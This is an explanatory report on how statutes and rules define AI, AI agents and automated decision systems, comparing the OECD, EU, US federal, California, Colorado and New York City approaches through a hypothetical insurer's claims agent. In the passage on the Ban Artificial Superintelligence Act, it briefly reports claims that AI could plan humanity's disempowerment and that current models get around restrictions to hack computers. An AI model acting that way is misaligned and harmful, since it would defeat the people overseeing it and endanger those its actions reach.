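# How law defines automated systems and AI agents in tax, labor and liability

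## What a legal definition of automation has to do

Several areas of law now depend on telling when a machine, rather than a person, is acting. Legislators and economists have proposed taxes on robots and on the use of artificial intelligence (AI). Some employment rules give workers rights when software ranks or dismisses them. Courts have to decide who pays when an automated system causes harm, and a growing number of statutes place AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Each of these needs a definition that lets an official, a judge or a company lawyer tell whether the rule covers a particular machine or decision. This is difficult because automation comes in degrees, and the same program may act alone in one case and advise a person in the next.

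Lawmakers have not agreed on how to define AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviewed 100 laws, national strategies and international agreements from 62 countries and international bodies. Thirty-two of these documents did not define AI, and a quarter of the jurisdictions used a definition broad enough to include a sundial.

### Scope definitions

A law's scope definition determines which systems, people or acts it covers. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it starts to apply. Most of the dispute over automation concerns what the law regulates, but whom it regulates also matters, because one firm (the developer) often builds a system that another (the deployer) uses on its customers or staff. Schuett also distinguishes the provision that sets what the law applies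 to ("this regulation applies to AI") from the one that defines the term ("AI means" followed by a description). A legislature can therefore widen or narrow a law by amending one definition, without changing any of the duties.

A legal definition can depart from a word's everyday meaning. In Canada's Criminal Code, "cattle" includes horses, pigs and goats. *Definitions*, Department of Justice Canada's guide for people who draft federal statutes, cites this as an example to avoid. The guide treats the definition of a law's central term as equivalent to a rule about where the law applies, and suggests moving it to the front of the law, where people will read it first. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide for clients of the office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives, lists the question of scope, "To whom or what does it apply?", before questions of administration,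 enforcement and timing.

### One insurer and four bodies of law

Suppose an insurer employs 20 claims clerks at $50,000 a year each. It installs an AI agent built by another firm. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as making payments. This one pays claims under $500 itself and passes the rest to a clerk with a recommendation. Eight clerks lose their jobs. The agent also scores the work of the remaining twelve, and the insurer dismisses one of them based on the score. The insurer also refuses a valid claim above $500 after the agent recommends refusal and a clerk goes along with it.

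For tax purposes, a legal definition of automation has to identify a tax base, the quantity to which the tax rate applies, and an auditor has to be able to check it. Knowing only that the insurer "uses automation" doesn't give a tax office an amount to tax. The base could be, for example, the one agent, the eight lost jobs, the $400,000 a year that the insurer no longer pays in wages, or the amount of computing the agent uses. At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, a tax on those wages would raise $20,000 a year.

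In employment law, the definition determines when an employer must do something, such as warn staff before a layoff or tell a worker that software scored them. It has to give a yes-or-no answer that the employer can work out in time to comply. In the example, eight clerks lost their jobs because the agent took over their tasks, while the ninth lost a job because of what the agent reported about that clerk's work. A rule about software that assists decisions on individual workers would cover the ninth dismissal but might well miss the other eight, if managers chose whom to let go without any software.

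Liability law determines who pays for a harm that has already happened. The policyholder whose claim was refused needs to know whose act the refusal was, and whether the agent counts as intelligent hardly matters. The agent owns nothing that a court could collect, so the possible payers are the insurer, the firm that built the agent and, at least in principle, the clerk who agreed to the refusal.

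AI statutes impose duties before anything goes wrong, so they need to define a class of systems that developers and regulators can recognize in advance. In the European Union's AI Act, for example, the duties for "high-risk" systems include testing before launch, keeping logs and arranging for people to oversee the system in use. A developer therefore needs to know before launch whether its system is high-risk.

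### The drafter's tools

Drafters have a small stock of devices for drawing the line, and most laws on automation mix several of them.

A threshold replaces a matter of judgment with a number. Department of Justice Canada gives the example of defining a "flock" as a group of at least 10 birds or sheep. Thresholds can also apply to firms. Winters, Cavello and Richardson, in a set of annotated legal definitions from the policy program Aspen Digital, describe the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a US bill that did not pass. It would have covered only entities above a certain size, measured by their receipts or by how much data they processed. Winters and colleagues write that legislators often set such thresholds to reach a few well-known companies without covering small businesses.

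A definition can list the cases it covers. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating employees, judging creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. The insurer's scoring of its clerks is on that list but paying claims is not, so an agent can be listed for only part of its work. The verb that introduces a list also matters. If an automated system "means" A, B and C, then D is excluded, but if it "includes" A, B and C, a court may still add D. Lists can also depend on other laws. As Weitzel points out, the Act also makes AI high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products. One of these is marine equipment, whose definition depends on international conventions, so a developer who wanted to identify every high-risk system would have to read maritime law.

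Exclusions remove cases that a definition would otherwise cover. California's privacy regulator finalized a rule on automated decision-making in September 2025 that excludes, among other things, spam filters, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, provided that they do not replace human decision-making. Whether one of these tools is excluded therefore depends on how it is used, not just on what kind of tool it is.

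When a fact that lawmakers care about is hard to prove, a legal presumption lets them infer it from a roughly correlated fact that is easy to prove, usually until someone shows otherwise. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers can count these operations, but nobody can measure systemic risk directly.

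Legislatures can also delegate part of the definition to a regulator. The European Commission may amend the list of high-risk uses and adjust the test for general-purpose models as the technology changes. California went further with a privacy statute that directed the state's privacy agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology but left the agency to define the term. In Weitzel's view, regulators can respond faster than legislatures, but delegation leaves firms less certain about what the law will cover next year.

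A rule can combine these approaches. Schuett gives the example of a rule that applies to facial recognition systems used for law enforcement and trained with one particular method. Each added condition narrows the range of systems covered and gives firms another way to avoid the rule.

### Covering too much or too little

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things the law was not meant to cover. In 2021 a New Jersey bill on consumer finance defined an automated decision system, roughly, as any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision-making". *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a briefing for state lawmakers from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, pointed out that this definition would probably cover software that estimates hourly highway traffic so that lanes can close automatically. Requiring impact assessments for such software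 would cost money without protecting anyone from an unfair loan decision.

A definition is under-inclusive when it leaves out things the law was meant to cover. Idaho officials cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, based on a formula in an Excel spreadsheet. A federal court eventually held the cuts unconstitutional. A law on automated decisions that exempted all spreadsheets would not have covered this case, even though cases like it are a main reason for such laws.

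Schuett connects both faults to general legal principles. Over-inclusion can conflict with proportionality, the principle that a measure should go no further than its aim requires, and under-inclusion makes a law ineffective. He adds that a definition should be precise, understandable to non-experts, practical to apply with the information available, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Meeting one of these requirements can make it harder to meet another. For instance, a training threshold of 10^25 operations is precise, but it stays useful only while the amount of training remains a fair guide to what a model can do.

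Since no definition fits perfectly, drafters have to choose whether to cover too much or too little. Weitzel would base the choice on the stakes. For autonomous weapons he prefers a definition that covers too much, because the worst outcome is a developer designing a weapon to fall outside it. For telemarketing he would accept one that covers too little, since a few extra nuisance calls do less harm than new compliance costs for every maker of mobile apps. Advocates differ more sharply. In *What's in a name*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, Winters (2022) argues for expansive definitions even if users of simple tools must then comply, because a simple system can do as much harm as a complex one. The Future of Privacy Forum also warns about simple tools, but worries that heavy duties will fall on ordinary operations. It prefers wording like that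 of a California bill limited to "high-risk" applications that materially affect a person. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) is fairly optimistic that policymakers can often fit a definition of AI to the particular application.

Part of this disagreement is about what happens to a system once the law covers it. An agency loses very little if its system is counted in a survey, but a great deal if the system is banned.

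### Richardson's two definitions

In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, Richardson (2022) built that difference into two definitions of an automated decision system, one nested inside the other. Such a system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision. Richardson wrote the definitions after workshops with scholars and practitioners from several fields. She had government agencies in mind, but she notes that the definitions can also apply to private firms.

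Both definitions have four components: the form the system takes, its role in decisions, the operations it performs and the parts of people's lives it affects. The comprehensive definition is broad on all four. It covers any tool, process, method or formula that uses computation to "automate, analyze, aid, augment, and/or replace" government decisions, judgments or policy implementation. It lists 25 verbs for what such a system may do, from predicting and scoring to merging and calculating, and nine kinds of impact, including effects on a person's needs, behavior and residence. The narrow definition covers only systems, software and processes that "aid or replace" those decisions. It gives five examples of operations (predicting, classifying, optimizing, identifying and recommending) and includes only impacts on opportunities, access, liberties, rights and safety.

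Richardson assigns the comprehensive definition to laws that set up investigations, such as one that creates a task force or orders agencies to list the systems they use, because the legislature does not yet know which systems exist and missing one would defeat the purpose. The narrow definition is for laws that ban systems or require audits and disclosure. If the insurer were a public agency, its agent would meet both definitions when it scores clerks. A spreadsheet that counts how many claims each clerk closes would arguably meet the comprehensive definition, but would meet the narrow one only once managers used the count to decide something about a clerk.

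Neither text names a technique such as "linear regression" or "neural networks". Richardson's reasons are that judges, officials and the public cannot all be expected to know such terms, and that the techniques will change. She is also wary of blanket exemptions, because they give developers a motive to design products that qualify. Her test is how an agency uses the tool. She would exempt an email spam filter, which computes and classifies but does not inform government decisions. An agency may use accounting software to choose where to lay off staff or cut services, so she would judge that software case by case.

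### The approaches on offer

Lawmakers, courts and scholars have built their tests on quite different facts about a case like the insurer's:

- Most recent AI statutes look to technical properties, and cover a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.
- Other rules, many of them about privacy or employment, turn on the human share in the decision, so that it matters how much the clerk who refused the claim really decided.
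- Product liability law offers a category that already exists, in which the agent is a thing that a firm made and supplied, and the injured person looks for a defect in it.
- The law of contract and agency offers another, in which the agent is the insurer's instrument, or something like its employee, and the insurer answers for what it does.
- Vehicle regulators grade automation in levels, according to how much of the driving the machine does and what remains for the person.
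- Tax proposals pick a unit to count, whether a robot, a lost job or a token, the small piece of text or other data in which AI companies measure use.
- Some laws leave the machine undefined and regulate conduct, so that refusing a valid claim is a breach whether a clerk, an agent or both together refused it.

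## Defining AI by its technical properties

The main argument for defining AI by technical properties is that the party that has to comply can apply the test early, using facts it already holds. A firm that builds a claims agent for an insurer, for example, knows how the software works before any policyholder files a claim, but it doesn't know how carefully a clerk will read the agent's recommendations or whether anyone will lose money. If several countries use the same wording, a firm that sells the agent in all of them needs to work out only once whether the definition covers it.

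*SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill about AI agents, argues for a general definition of AI that is simple and starts out broad. It should be simple because a firm's liability can depend on it, and businesses and courts should not have to work through highly technical questions of system design. It should start out broad because a legislature can more easily narrow a definition for a particular law, for example by defining a "covered AI system", than widen one that proves too narrow. California's definition took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes.

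### Where the wording came from

Most current definitions derive from a non-binding 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The recommendation described an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by humans.

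The US Congress copied this definition almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It added a second sentence, adapted from an OECD expert group, saying that such systems perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. The expert group had also allowed for models that people build by hand. Congress left that out, so the federal definition is narrower than its first sentence suggests.

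The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software built with any technique on an attached list, which included machine learning, logic-based methods and "statistical approaches". Critics objected that this covered much ordinary software, and the EU's legislators moved to the OECD's approach. The OECD revised its definition in 2023. It dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, since a system can learn goals from its training data that nobody wrote down. It also added "content" to the outputs, which suited the new text and image generators, and made inference central to the definition. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the revised definition closely, as do the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and a Texas statute of 2025.

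California's legislature adopted its definition of AI in 2024 through AB 2885. According to the Assembly committee, the drafters worked mainly from the OECD's 2023 text and took the phrase "engineered or machine-based" from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs named | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | human-defined | makes outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | not mentioned |
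| US federal, 2021 | human-defined | makes outputs, using a model built by automated analysis | predictions, recommendations, decisions | not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | explicit or implicit | infers how to generate outputs | the same, plus content | systems vary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | explicit or implicit | infers how to generate outputs | the same, plus content | possible, not required |
| California, 2024 | explicit or implicit | can infer how to generate outputs | none listed | not mentioned |

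The shared definition has several versions, and the US federal government still uses the oldest. Both President Biden's 2023 order on AI and President Trump's January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) used this version, which is in section 9401(3).

### The European definition, element by element

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but no other government has explained this type of definition in as much detail. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements. A system can meet the definition even if some elements are present only during development or only during use.

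"Machine-based" excludes almost nothing. The Commission would include quantum computers and even biological material, as long as it computes.

The autonomy requirement is easier to meet than the word suggests. The Commission excludes only systems that run under full manual control. A system can qualify even if a person types in every input, as long as nobody specified its output exactly. The insurer's agent would therefore count as autonomous even if a clerk had to approve every payment.

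Adaptiveness, meaning that a system keeps learning in use, is optional because the Act provides only that a system "may" have it. A model that its developer freezes before release can still be an AI system. The requirement that a system have objectives also excludes little, because the objectives can be explicit, such as an error rate that the developer tells the system to minimize, or implicit, meaning that an observer could infer them from the system's behavior or training data.

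Inference is the most important element, and the Commission calls it indispensable. The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) describe it as a capacity to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. They contrast AI with systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Two kinds of technique qualify as AI under this test. They are machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The Commission gives early programs for medical diagnosis as an example of the second.

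The line between AI and ordinary software is hard to draw for logic-based systems, because people also wrote the rules in those diagnostic programs. The difference seems to be that a diagnostic program combines its encoded knowledge to reach conclusions nobody wrote out, while ordinary software follows steps written in advance. The Commission gives no measure of how much combining a program must do to count as AI.

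It does name four kinds of software that fall outside, on the ground that they have only a limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their own output:

- tools that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimization
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or running a spreadsheet without AI features
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula
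- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's sales as the average of past sales

Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but the words "such as" leave the list open. The final element requires that outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which the Commission takes to include digital spaces and data flows as well as physical objects such as a robot arm. Nearly any program that someone uses for a purpose meets both conditions, so in practice Article 3(1) is almost a test of inference alone.

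### A formula, a credit score and a language model

Suppose the insurer uses a spreadsheet formula to refuse every claim that arrives more than 90 days after the loss. The formula runs on a machine, produces a decision without anyone specifying the result for each claim, and affects the policyholder. But it does not infer anything, because a manager chose the 90-day limit, so it falls outside the EU definition and probably outside California's, which also uses the verb "infer". It would meet the first sentence of the federal definition but probably not the second, since no automated analysis produced a model.

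A credit score from logistic regression is harder to classify. Logistic regression is a decades-old statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A lender has a computer find the weights that best fit its records of which past borrowers defaulted. For example, the result might be z = −2 + 3u − 0.1y, where u is the share of available credit that the applicant has used and y is years as a customer. The estimated probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−z). An applicant with u = 0.8 and y = 4 gets z = 0, a probability of 50 percent. One with u = 0.3 and y = 9 gets z = −2, or about 12 percent. If the lender refuses anyone above 20 percent, only the second applicant gets the loan.

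Once the lender has its weights, the whole model fits in one spreadsheet cell. If a credit officer had picked 3 and −0.1 from experience, the formula and every decision would be the same, but the EU definition would exclude it as a rule that a person set. Classification under this definition can therefore depend on how the weights were chosen, so a regulator who sees only the formula can't classify the system.

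The Commission's guidelines add to the uncertainty over whether a credit score built with regression counts as AI. Fitting weights to labeled examples is a standard form of machine learning, which suggests that the score is covered. But the Commission names linear and logistic regression among the established methods in its passage on optimization, and treats long use as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing. Lenders have used regression scores for decades, so a bank could argue that its score is not AI.

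The exclusion is probably best read as covering tools that make regression faster, not every decision model that regression produces. The Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and it would be strange to do so while excluding one of the most common ways of judging it. The federal definition covers the score more clearly, since a computer abstracted the loan records into a model.

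A large language model meets every version of the definition. It learned its patterns from text and generates content that nobody specified, and it still qualifies if it is frozen before release. Developers choose what the model is trained to do, which should satisfy the phrase "human-defined objectives" in the federal text. The classification is a poor guide to risk, because the same model can draft a birthday card or recommend refusing a claim. The EU therefore attaches most duties to narrower categories, such as high-risk uses, from which developers can sometimes exempt their own systems.

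### Robodebt and the rules that people write

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits, and would demand repayment unless they could prove otherwise.

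The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion of such debts from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

None of this required inference. Officials chose the averaging rule and a computer applied it at scale, which is close to what the EU recital excludes from AI. The exclusion is awkward because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. A regression used to estimate who had been overpaid would be on that list, but a formula that wrongly classed people as overpaid would not, because it does not meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Richardson's narrow definition of an automated decision system names no technique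 and would have covered both.

Defining AI by inference also fits poorly with the California committee's own view that a durable definition should depend on what a system does, not how it does it. Robodebt and a machine-learning system could send the same letter to the same person, but only the machine-learning system would count as AI under an inference test.

Defenders of the technical approach reply that other law already reaches such systems, and Robodebt supports them to a fair extent. The scheme was unlawful under Australia's existing social security law, because an average is not evidence of what a person earned in a given fortnight. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a Federal Court case that was brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, and involved no AI statute. EU data protection law likewise restricts certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing, whatever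 the technique. AI statutes also require testing and documentation largely because nobody can read a learned model's rules, a problem Robodebt did not have. The royal commission found that officials had legal advice as early as 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. A duty to test the software probably would not have stopped people who went ahead despite that advice.

The reply is weaker on timing, because ordinary law took about four years to stop the scheme, and by then hundreds of thousands of people had received demands. The main advantage of an AI statute is that it applies before the harm, and systems outside the definition do not get that protection. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It framed both recommendations around automation, so they would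 cover even a simple formula.

### The federal definition under a new name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order cites no consultation other than a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

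The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) did not change the law. As the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), SI in the order encompasses the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), and existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. A modest credit-scoring model that counted as AI for a federal agency on September 28 counted as Super Intelligence the next day. Wiley's lawyers saw a practical risk that the new term may diverge from those used in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs.

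The order could still lead to a substantive change. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI and say whether it should replace the existing one. The period ended on November 28, and no draft appears to have become public by early December. The effect will depend largely on whether Kratsios proposes only a new label or a new test. If Congress reserved the term for very capable systems and put that test into section 9401(3), every law and order that refers to the section would stop covering simpler models without being individually amended.

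California's governor, Gavin Newsom, answered a day later with an order that keeps the name "Artificial Intelligence" in the state. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described the order as "declaring the obvious". By then, AB 2885's definition had been in force for 21 months.

### Banning systems for what they could lead to

Six days before the renaming order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses nearly the same word for something quite different. The bill defines superintelligence by capability, without reference to inference or any technique. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to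 do so. The term also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would be permanent, that a separate pause on the most advanced systems would last until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

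Because a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late, the bill also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any feature that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six.

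Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that current models already meet its definition. The sponsors had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits the bill lists. Schlangen also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" it. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

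On the text that Schlangen quotes, this reading looks right. Whether it exposes a drafting error depends on the bill's aim. If the sponsors want to stop only a future machine that outthinks people, the precursor clause covers far too much. Their statements about current models, however, suggest that they want to stop today's leading laboratories from going further. In that case, the clause covers what they intended, and the word "superintelligence" in the title is misleading. Even then, the bill's two mechanisms seem to overlap on the models that matter most, because systems that the precursor clause bans outright could hardly benefit from a temporary pause followed by federal approval.

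"Could lead to" is also a weaker test than it may appear. A developer can count training operations, and an evaluator can measure whether a model automates a given research task, but neither can establish in advance that a trait would lead to superintelligence. This is presumably why the drafters added a list.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Its drafters would first have to define that term, which the current bill uses once without defining.

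## Defining automation by how much a human decides

People who received a Robodebt letter complained that nobody had looked at their case, and that complaint would apply whether an official wrote the averaging rule or a computer learned it. Many privacy and employment laws therefore define automation mainly by how much of the decision a person still makes, rather than by the kind of software.

The argument for this approach is that people are owed protection when an organization hands a judgment about them to software. A manager considering dismissing a claims clerk can listen to the clerk's explanation, notice that the clerk spent the month on the hardest files, and answer for the decision later. The clerk loses these protections when a score replaces the manager's judgment, whether the score came from a neural network or a spreadsheet column. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who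 wrote a bill on the subject, said in a release from his office, "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around."

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) deleted references to AI from its rule on automated decisions. One commenter worried that companies would then claim their algorithms were AI and so exempt. The CPPA disagreed because the rule applies to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making. This kind of test also avoids the puzzle over credit scores, because it doesn't depend on how a lender chose its weights.

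Unlike a technical definition, this test is hard for a developer to apply in advance. Colorado's current law addresses this by requiring developers to make disclosures only about uses they marketed, configured or contracted for.

When New York City consulted on its rule for hiring software, a commenter on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) page described a recruiter who scans a résumé for ten seconds, decides on gut feeling and records no reasons. That decision may well be less accurate than a skills test. But the case for protection depends on whether rejected people can find out why and have someone reconsider, not on whether humans are more accurate. This recruiter doesn't offer an explanation or reconsideration either.

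### From "solely" to "support"

Laws of this type differ mainly in how large the machine's share must be before they apply.

| Rule | Operative words | What the rule then requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | a decision "based solely on automated processing" | a right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions |
| California privacy agency's rule, 2025 | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | notice, an explanation, and a chance to opt out or appeal |
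| New York City Local Law 144, 2021 | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | a yearly bias audit and notice |
| California SB 947, 2026 | "rely solely" and "primarily relies" | no sole reliance; a human check and notice for primary reliance |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 (replaced) | "substantial factor" | care to prevent discrimination |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | "materially influence" | notice, an explanation, and human review on request |
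| EU Platform Work Directive, 2024 | "take or support" decisions | disclosure and oversight; a human must decide on dismissals |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A decision falls outside the article if even one employee makes a real contribution to it, but European regulators don't count a token human role. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

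The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It defines automated decision-making systems broadly, so a platform has to tell workers even about software that only supports decisions on their pay or assignments. It is stricter about the most serious decisions, requiring a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. The broad definition is tolerable because the duty that applies to every covered system is fairly light.

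California's privacy rule, by contrast, narrowed as the agency revised it. An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions, but the final version dropped those words, leaving what the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described as a relatively narrow definition. A business "substantially replaces" human decision-making only if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that decisions with human involvement fall outside the rule. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

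A company can leave the rule's scope by appointing a competent reviewer. The agency arguably wants this, but it means the protection disappears once a company says its reviewer is competent. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

### How a rule narrowed New York City's law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have it independently audited every year to compare how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The Council didn't define "substantially assist", but on an ordinary reading the phrase would cover a résumé score that a recruiter takes seriously.

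The city agency in charge of enforcement then defined the phrase. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" a decision only if it does one of three things:

- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
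- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's own decision

Relying solely on the output and letting it overrule a person both look more like replacing a decision than assisting one. Only the weighting test gives the word "assist" a separate meaning, and that test has odd results. If an employer gives a score and an interview 50 percent each, the law does not apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. The law does apply to an employer that uses ten criteria and gives the score 19 percent and each of the others 9 percent, although the score counts for far less.

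A law firm wrote in the National Law Review that the law probably covers a tool only when its output is the most significant factor or the only one. The research group Data & Society objected to the wording while it was still a proposal. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that employers rarely use these tools to make the final choice. The software scores and sorts the applicants, and then a person picks from those near the top. Data & Society suspected that most job seekers scored by an algorithm would get no protection, and it did not believe the Council had intended this.

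The adopted text addresses part of this objection. It covers rankings, and one of its examples is an employer that still needs an audit even though it uses a tool only for early résumé screening. If a ranking alone determines who gets an interview, the tool has made that decision, even though a person later chooses whom to hire. This matters because most applicants get no further than the early stages. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 for each.

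The objection still holds for mixed cases. A recruiter might have 300 résumés ranked by software, read the first 30 and stop. The ranking has in effect rejected the other 270, and the best reading of the rule would cover that. But the employer can say that the software only suggested a reading order and that the recruiter judged every résumé on its merits. Few employers have published audits under the law.

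The department's choice is also defensible, because every keyword filter "assists" a recruiter in some sense, and an employer needs to know before using a tool whether it must commission an audit. An employer can look up the weights in its own procedure, but it would have to guess if the test were only "substantially assist."

Apart from the question of human judgment, the rule also limited the law to tools in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance. A résumé score with weights that a personnel manager chose therefore falls outside the law, even if the employer relies on nothing else. Data & Society wanted the rule to cover any algorithmic scoring, however the employer built it. If people need protection whenever someone hands over a judgment about them, Data & Society was right, because a rejected applicant can't tell the two kinds of score apart.

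### California's second attempt

In 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to tell workers before using such systems in a wide range of employment decisions. Governor Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, objecting that it imposed notice duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

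McNerney tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 and which takes effect on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, sorts dismissals and disciplinary decisions by how far the employer relied on the system:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system.
- An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output has to direct a person to corroborate the decision. It must also give the worker a written notice, and a description of the worker's own data on request.
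- An employer that uses the output as a lesser factor has neither of these duties.

SB 7 also distinguished between sole and primary reliance, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2025). The two bills differ mainly in the duties they impose, and little in how they define an automated decision system. SB 947 covers software used to "assist or replace" human discretion, wording that comes from an existing state code, according to a California Senate analysis. The legislature removed duties instead. SB 947 does not require notice before use, and its final text lacks the limits on predicting workers' behavior and on setting pay from their data that appear in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version. Drafters can thus keep a broad definition and still leave innocuous tools alone by attaching duties to a narrower set of uses.

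The statute does not define "primarily", so it isn't obvious whether the word applies when an employer gives a score 40 percent of the weight and two other factors 30 percent each. New York's rule would cover this case, but California courts have no such rule to apply.

The requirement to corroborate is also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the data that produced the score as well as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file or the worker's output. Suppose the agent marks a clerk down for closing only 30 claims in a month, and the reviewer looks up the figure and confirms it. That check can satisfy much of the law's wording, even if the reviewer learns nothing new and never asks whether the claims were unusually complicated. A careful reviewer can still stop the dismissal, because the law forbids using an output that the reviewer finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

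### Colorado's move from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made an important decision about a person or were a "substantial factor" in making it. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. The law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

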